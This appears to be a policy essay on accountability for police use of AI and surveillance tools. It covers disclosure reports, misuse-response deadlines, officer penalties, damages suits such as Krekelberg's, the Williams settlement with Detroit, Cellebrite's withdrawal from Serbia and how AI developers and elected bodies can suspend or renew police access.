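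An exception can defeat a disclosure rule, as the federal AI inventories show. NAIAC's *Expand the AI Use Case Inventory* (2024), from a committee that advised the president on AI, examined the Justice Department's early disclosures. For 2022 the department published one page listing one use, an FBI system for sorting tips. It omitted face recognition, which the FBI had used for almost a decade, from both that inventory and the 2023 update. Federal auditors still found that the department had complied with the inventory rules, because it had classed the missing programmes as "sensitive law enforcement", a judgement it made itself with no outside check.

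The FBI's inventory now includes face recognition, but even a complete inventory would not show how often staff use each system. An entry for "AI-assisted record search" would be the same whether staff used the system twice a year or 20,000 times.

In the EU, the AI Act places police, migration and border systems in a secure, non-public section of its register. Regulators can therefore see what a force has deployed, which American city councils often can't, but journalists and defence lawyers can't look it up. For live face recognition, however, the Commission must publish yearly reports that combine figures from member states and leave out sensitive operational details. Similar reports would work for less-restricted models.

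### What a yearly report should count

A force should first publish its policy on using AI, so that readers know what the figures measure. NAIAC's *Require Public Use Policies for High-Risk AI* (2024) recommends that the policy cover the technology's purpose, permitted and forbidden uses, the offences it may help investigate, who may use it and after what training, when officers need approval, how long the force keeps data, and who it may share the data with. A force using a less-restricted model should also state which safeguards are off and why.

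The yearly report then gives the figures. The figures here are for a fictional police force that uses such a model to summarise and translate abusive messages.

| What to count | Invented figure | What it tells the reader |
|---|---|---|
| Requests for approval, and refusals | 410 and 22 | Whether approvers ever say no |
| People affected, and the most in one task | 2,900 and 340 | How far the searches reach |
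| Emergency uses, and how many an approver later rejected | 3 and 1 | Whether officers are avoiding ordinary approval |
| Requests that the model still refused | 57 | Whether officers are pushing at the remaining limits |
| Cases with charges, and cases in which the defence was told | 38 and 36 | Whether the force is meeting its duty to defendants |
| AI errors that reached a court, a prosecutor or another public body | 2 | Whether officers' checks work |
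| Records reviewed at random, and confirmed misuse | 1,500 and 1 | How hard anyone looked |
| Requests from other agencies | 6 | Whether the force is lending the tool out |

Local reporters would probably start with the two cases in which nobody told the defence that AI had been used. The force should explain those cases in the report and tell the defendants before publishing it. It should also give the number of people affected for each type of offence, so that readers can see whether a model bought for harassment cases is now used mostly for something else.

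Favorable figures don't prove that a force behaved well, because a reviewer may miss some misuse. The independent reviewer should therefore compile the figures from the original logs, explain how they were checked and state what they omit. Letting the force write its own account, as the Justice Department did with its inventory, would be unwise.

### The argument that disclosure reveals methods

Police say that criminals read these reports too, and some details do deserve protection. If a force announced which model of phone its laboratory could open, suspects would switch phones and the manufacturer would probably fix the flaw. If a small town reported using one undercover AI persona in a year when it had only one drugs investigation, the report would effectively identify the target.

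NAIAC accepted that agencies may withhold information that would substantially undermine a live investigation or put someone at risk, but found it hard to imagine a police tool whose mere existence had to stay secret. It wanted agencies to document each decision to withhold information, get their chief AI officer's approval and accept outside oversight. NAIAC's law enforcement subcommittee, which helped prepare this advice, included an assistant chief of the Miami police.

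Delaying and aggregating figures deals with most of the remaining risk. A force can hold back figures from a live case until it ends, then add them to the next report. It can give ranges for small numbers, such as "fewer than five", or combine its figures with those of neighbouring forces. The independent reviewer sees the exact numbers throughout and sets a date for releasing anything withheld, so that no delay becomes permanent. The United States has published wiretap figures for more than fifty years, and its police still use wiretaps.

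Defendants can't wait for a yearly report, because they may be in prison by the time it comes out. If police want to keep a method from the defence, a judge should see all the material privately and decide whether giving the defence a summary would be enough for a fair trial. If it wouldn't, prosecutors have to choose between disclosing the method and dropping the charge.

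## Responding to misuse and withdrawing access

The police force should deal with a case of misuse before it appears in a yearly report. The order of the steps matters because an officer who learns of an investigation too early may destroy evidence, and a person in custody can't wait for a full inquiry.

| Step | Deadline after a credible report | Reason for the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Preserve the log | One hour | An administrator can delete records in minutes |
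| 2. Suspend the user | The same hour, once the copy is safe | An agent can run thousands of queries in an hour |
| 3. Tell the independent reviewer | 24 hours | The force shouldn't have time to decide privately that nothing happened |
| 4. Find and notify the people affected | At once if anyone may be in danger, otherwise 30 days | The time limit for suing may already be running |
| 5. Correct cases that relied on the result | Three days if someone is in custody, 180 days for a full review | A wrong result may be keeping someone in jail |
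| 6. Decide on the agency's access | 90 days | The reviewer needs time to report, but a temporary suspension shouldn't drift on |

The 24 hours and the 180 days come from rules that Detroit adopted for face recognition. The other deadlines are suggestions.

Someone outside the user's unit should copy the log, including the prompts and outputs, and ask the developer and the database owners to keep their own records. Suspension has to cover open sessions, running agents and any software keys as well as the password. Suspension isn't a punishment, and the force can reverse it the next day if someone else turns out to have used the officer's login. Flock's audit tool already suspends flagged users automatically.

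If an officer seems to be tracking a former partner, the force should warn the former partner before the officer learns of the investigation. If the chief is the suspect, the reviewer should run the whole response. The EU's Law Enforcement Directive also requires European forces to report most personal data breaches to the regulator within 72 hours.

A notification letter should give the dates, the records opened, the officer's name and how to complain. If a letter would seriously damage a live investigation, the reviewer can allow a delay of up to 90 days. The force must also trace where the result went, because another agency may have copied a false lead into its own files.

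### Penalties for officers

A police force can discipline an officer sooner than a prosecutor can charge one, and on less evidence. But in the Associated Press count of database misuse, only about half of the recorded penalties were firings, suspensions or resignations.

Detroit's face recognition rules are much stricter on paper. They classify any violation as major misconduct, make dismissal the penalty and require the department to check whether a crime was committed. But a sergeant may not report a careless colleague if he expects her to be fired. Dismissal would also be an absurd penalty for typing errors, which accounted for more than half of the FBI searches that failed the legal standard in the year after April 2024.

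Retraining is enough for an honest mistake that an officer reports promptly. Dismissal is appropriate for an officer who searches for private reasons, lies in the reason field or tampers with the log. Prosecutors have acted in some of the worst cases, such as those of the Costa Mesa officer who tracked his wife and the five officers charged in Indianapolis. They are less likely to spend time on an officer who looked up a television presenter out of curiosity, so the victim of that kind of misuse may have to sue.

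### Damages and Amy Krekelberg's suit

The US Driver's Privacy Protection Act lets people sue anyone who knowingly obtains, discloses or uses their details from a motor vehicle record for a purpose the law doesn't permit. It sets minimum damages of $2,500, so a victim doesn't have to put a dollar figure on the harm. A court can add punitive damages for wilful or reckless disregard of the law.

Amy Krekelberg, a Minneapolis police officer, learned from a letter in 2013 that someone had accessed her driver's licence data. She asked the state for an audit, which listed about 1,000 accesses by more than 40 agencies since 2003. The audit didn't name the officers, so she sued and then subpoenaed their names. As Judge Gruender (2021) recounted in *Amy Krekelberg v. City of Minneapolis*, she added the officers to the suit almost a year and a half after filing it, and the court dismissed the claims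 against many of them as too late.

Her remaining claims at trial covered 74 searches by 58 Minneapolis officers. The jury awarded $285,000 against the city, plus $150,000 in punitive damages against each of two officers who had looked her up once. In 2021 the appeals court threw out the full $585,000 and ordered a new trial. It held that the jury should not have heard about 850 other searches, about harassment after she sued, or that the city would pay the two officers' damages. But it ruled that the city could be liable for its officers' searches even where she had sued the officers too late.

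The Star Tribune reported that the city settled for $315,000 plus legal fees, nine years after she sued. Minneapolis paid about $1.5 million in all such suits over a decade. Anne Marie Rasmusson, a former St Paul officer, collected more than $1 million from several cities. When Minneapolis approved its share, the city attorney told the Star Tribune that the city had weighed the risk of having to pay her legal fees if it kept fighting the suit. The $2,500 minimum added to that risk.

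Federal judges dismissed most of the Minnesota suits, according to MPR News' *8th Circuit upholds dismissal of many license lookup cases* (2016). Some plaintiffs sued too late, and others couldn't show that the searches had an improper purpose. The appeals court accepted in 2015 that a pattern of searches could be enough to suggest an improper purpose, according to Justia's summary of *McDonough v. Anoka Cnty* (2015). The searches for Alix Kendall, a morning television presenter, had an obvious pattern. Officers and others had looked her up 3,844 times in nine years, including several hundred times while she was live on air, the Star Tribune reported. Minneapolis paid her $193,500.

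Cities are also hard to hold responsible for failing to supervise their officers. In *Loeffler v. City of Duluth* (2018), as published by Justia, the appeals court required facts suggesting that the city had knowingly let an officer use the database for private reasons. A city can more easily deny knowing about such misuse if it never reviews its logs.

Damages have compensated some victims, but slowly and at taxpayers' expense. They probably do more to get a council's attention than to deter individual officers. The Act covers only motor vehicle records, so it wouldn't help someone whose private messages an officer had run through a model.

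Where the Act does apply, AI agents could greatly increase the damages owed. In the invented warehouse fire, the first request would have opened 7,500 vehicle records. If a court found the purpose unlawful and awarded the minimum for each record, the force would owe $18.75 million. A legislature that extends this kind of law to AI searches should keep a fixed minimum for each person but let judges reduce a total that would bankrupt a small town. It should also start the time limit for suing when the victim is notified, rather than at the time of the search, as the current Act does.

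### Excluding evidence

American judges can exclude evidence that police obtained through an unconstitutional search. The threat matters to detectives because they can lose a case they have spent months on. But exclusion protects only people whom prosecutors charge, so it would not have helped Krekelberg, who was never a suspect.

Breaking a police policy, or a developer's usage policy, doesn't usually make a search unconstitutional. Even when a search is unconstitutional, prosecutors can use the evidence if police also found it independently or would inevitably have found it. In *Herring v. United States* (2009), officers arrested a man because a neighbouring county's database still listed a warrant that a court had withdrawn months earlier. The Supreme Court let prosecutors use the drugs and gun the officers found, because the error came from isolated carelessness. It said exclusion is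 meant for deliberate, reckless or grossly negligent conduct, or in some circumstances for recurring negligence. A force that had ignored a reviewer's warnings would find it harder to argue that its next error was isolated.

English judges can exclude prosecution evidence that would make a trial unfair, but they don't have to exclude it just because police broke a rule. A legislature that wants exclusion to be mandatory has to pass a law requiring it, as Congress did for wiretaps. Such a law could bar prosecutors from relying on any model output that police obtained without the required approval or log, while letting the defence use it.

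### Robert Williams's settlement with Detroit

In 2018 someone stole from a Shinola shop in Detroit. Police ran a still from the security video through face recognition, which returned Robert Williams as a possible match. They then showed six photos to an employee who had seen the video but not the theft itself. The employee picked Williams, and police arrested him for a crime he hadn't committed.

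Detroit had no policy on face recognition when it ran the search, according to the ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit*. The suit also alleged that the detective had misled the magistrate by omitting facts from the warrant application. In June 2024 the city agreed to pay Williams $300,000 and change its rules, as White (2024) reported in *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect*.

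Detroit's 2019 rules said that a face recognition match was only a lead and could never be the sole basis for an arrest, and that officers who broke the rules could be fired, according to BridgeDetroit, a local news site. In February 2023, Detroit police still wrongly arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, after a face recognition match. FOX 2 Detroit's *Facial recognition software blasted by DPD board of commissioners* reported that the police chief, James White, blamed bad detective work rather than the software and put the detective under internal investigation.

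The weakness in a rule against relying on a match alone is that an officer can add a photo line-up and call it a second piece of evidence. Face recognition picks out people who look like the suspect, so a witness may well pick the same person. The settlement, attached to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2024), deals with this directly:

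- Police may not arrest someone, or ask for a warrant, on a match and a line-up alone. They need further independent, reliable evidence.
- They may not hold a photo line-up unless a supervisor finds independent evidence against the suspect, and only people who saw the suspect in person may view it.
- Two examiners and a supervisor must sign off on a lead, and two commanding officers must approve an arrest based on it.
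- The lead report must list whatever makes the image unreliable. Officers attach it to any warrant request and give it to prosecutors if they bring charges.
- If police search for someone solely because of their politics, religion, race or lawful activities, the department must tell the mayor, council leaders and police board within 24 hours.

A force could apply the first rule to language models almost unchanged. If a model names a suspect and then summarises the messages that supposedly incriminate him, the summary isn't independent evidence.

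Detroit also had to review its old cases within 180 days. Auditors were to check every face recognition lead from February 2017 to August 2023 that preceded an arrest or a warrant, look for independent evidence, and tell the prosecutor about any case where they found none. This was possible only because the department had logged requests since 2017. The new rules require an audit trail for one year, which is much too short for a similar review.

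The department's use of face recognition has since fallen to 28 searches in 2024 and nine in 2025, down 91% from 2023. The department credits the new rules, though publicity about Woodruff's case, which became widely known in 2023, may also have contributed. Only one of the nine searches produced a lead, and none broke the policy, according to the Detroit Police Department's *Weekly Report on Facial Recognition* (2025).

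These are the department's own figures, and they're hard to check from outside. A spokesperson told BridgeDetroit in spring 2026 that the review of old cases was complete but couldn't immediately supply a summary, so the public didn't learn how many arrests lacked independent evidence. The department can also ask the state police to run searches, which it says it includes in its reports. When BridgeDetroit asked the state for the state's own count, the state wanted $1,000 for the records.

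The court can enforce the settlement until June 2028, and the department can't weaken the protections before then, which is an advantage over an ordinary police policy. Nobody monitors compliance for the court, though, so Williams's lawyers would have to discover a breach and file a motion.

### Cellebrite's withdrawal from Serbia

In theory, suppliers can act faster than courts. Cellebrite, an Israeli company, sells police the tools to break into locked phones and copy their contents. In December 2024 Amnesty International reported that Serbian police and intelligence officers had used the tools on the phones of journalists and activists, and had then installed spyware on some of the phones.

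Cellebrite (2024) promised to investigate, and ten weeks later it announced that it was stopping "the relevant customers" from using its products for the time being. It didn't name the customers or say what they would have to do to regain access. Amnesty International's *Serbia* (2025) called the decision a critical first step. Amnesty wanted Cellebrite to overhaul its checks before reinstating anyone, and Serbia to set up independent oversight before importing more such technology.

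In April 2025, two months after the announcement, Serbia's interior ministry bought more than 30 Cellebrite licences from a Belgrade reseller under a four-year agreement dating from 2022. The SHARE Foundation's *Abuses Fail to Dislodge Cellebrite from Serbia* reports that Radio Free Europe found the purchase in public procurement records. Cellebrite may have withdrawn access from only some units within the ministry, but it has not disclosed enough to confirm this.

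The abuse of activists' phones has continued. EDRi's *14 students and opposition politicians targeted by spyware in Serbia* (2026) reported that spyware had targeted at least 14 people since the start of the year, including a student whose phone the police had confiscated during questioning. No evidence links Cellebrite's tools to the new cases. Criminal complaints about the earlier cases are still pending.

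Cellebrite had similar trouble in Russia after it cancelled its contracts there in March 2021. Three months later, Russian authorities used its tools on the iPhone of Andrey Pivovarov, an opposition activist, according to The Citizen Lab's *Russia Breaks Into Human Rights Activist’s Phone With Cellebrite*. The equipment could work offline, and much of it kept working without updates. Cellebrite stated in its licence that it could disable the equipment remotely, but earlier reporting suggested that this didn't work well, if at all.

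David Gee, Cellebrite's chief marketing officer, replied in a letter to The Citizen Lab that any later use in Russia was unauthorised and that old equipment soon stops working on new phones (Gee, 2026, *Response Requested*). Phone exploits probably do go out of date this way, but that did little to protect Pivovarov. Cellebrite now says it is moving customers to subscriptions and that devices will stop working as soon as a licence expires. The Citizen Lab also wants each customer's tool to leave a unique signed mark on every phone it copies, so that an examiner could later identify the customer.

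Cellebrite doesn't seem to have cancelled its contracts in Kenya or Jordan, where The Citizen Lab found similar abuse. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Alleged abuse of Cellebrite's forensic extraction technology against Kenyan activist* asked why the company had investigated the Serbian allegations but not the Kenyan ones. If a supplier decides case by case and in private whether to withdraw access, its customers can't tell what conduct would make them lose it.

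### What an AI developer can enforce

An AI developer that runs the model on its own servers can cut off access more effectively than Cellebrite could in Russia, because it can close an account in seconds. If the agency runs the model in a separate government system, the developer may need the agency's cooperation to withdraw access.

Knowing when to withdraw access is harder than withdrawing it. A developer that keeps requests can notice a stolen login, a sudden jump in volume or repeated attempts to write an exploit, but it can't tell whether a warrant exists or whether the woman in a prompt is the officer's former wife. Under zero data retention, it may see almost nothing. Outsiders found the abuses in Serbia and Russia by examining phones, but using a model to read someone's public posts leaves no trace on that person's phone. Developers will therefore depend on reports from reviewers,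 and should tell reviewers where to send them and how soon to expect an answer.

A developer loses revenue when it cuts off a customer, and a government customer can retaliate, as the Pentagon did when it labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk. A small police force has no such power, but a federal agency might. Disputes can also end without a clear account of what happened, as Paragon's did in Italy. The developer's decision to withdraw access would be easier to defend if the contract specified in advance what would trigger it. The contract could require suspension within a day of a written finding of misuse by the independent reviewer, so that the developer wouldn't have to judge the police.

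An agency that loses access can download an altered open-weight model instead. Nobody can switch that model off remotely, and if it summarises messages well today, it will still do so in five years, whereas an old phone exploit stops working. A suspension should therefore bar the unit from using any model for the task.

Police still need data for the model to search, which gives database owners a good deal of power. A vehicle register can reject queries from any software that isn't on an approved list, and federal rules let the FBI cancel an agency's access to its criminal history systems for violations. Detroit similarly suspends face searches for any outside agency that breaks its policy, until the agency complies. These measures don't stop a detective from pasting messages the force already holds into a model, so the force has to control what software its staff install.

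### Deciding whether an agency keeps its access

The elected body shouldn't automatically withdraw a force's access to the model because one officer misused it. If the force's own audit caught the officer and the force met the deadlines, withdrawal would punish the force for finding misuse. The elected body should withdraw access if supervisors knew about the misuse, if someone altered or disabled the log, if the force hid the case from the reviewer, or if the same misuse recurs after the force claims to have fixed the problem. It can withdraw access for one task and keep it for others.

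A sunset clause deals with the slower failures, such as a tool that nobody needs any more, because the force has to make the case for keeping it. Without a renewal test, the vote can become a formality. These are the things a force should have to show:

| What the force must show | Evidence | Reason to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| It still needs fewer restrictions | The original failed requests, run again on the current public model | The public model now does the work |
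| The model has been useful | Cases in which officers confirmed its output from the source, and cases in which it misled them | The force doesn't know |
| The log is complete | Counts that match the developer's and the database owners' | An unexplained gap |
| Someone looked for misuse | The reviewer's random sample and planted test cases | The review didn't happen |
| It dealt with the misuse it found | The date on which it finished each step of the response | Missed deadlines without a good reason |
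| It told defendants | A list matching charges to disclosures | A defendant who still doesn't know |

Detroit's face recognition programme would struggle to pass the second test. The department told BridgeDetroit that it has no figures on how often a search led to an arrest or conviction.

The reviewer should report how much misuse the sample could have detected and whether the force has fixed the causes of the misuse it found. The test shouldn't require zero misuse, because that would encourage the force not to look for it.

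Access also has to end in practice when its authorisation expires. Section 702 surveillance can continue for up to a year after its statute expires, and Serbia's ministry could renew its licences under an agreement signed years earlier. For a less-restricted model, the account should revert automatically to standard safeguards at midnight on the last day. The force keeps its logs and can go on using the public model. If it misses the vote because of a late report, it can reapply with the report the following month.
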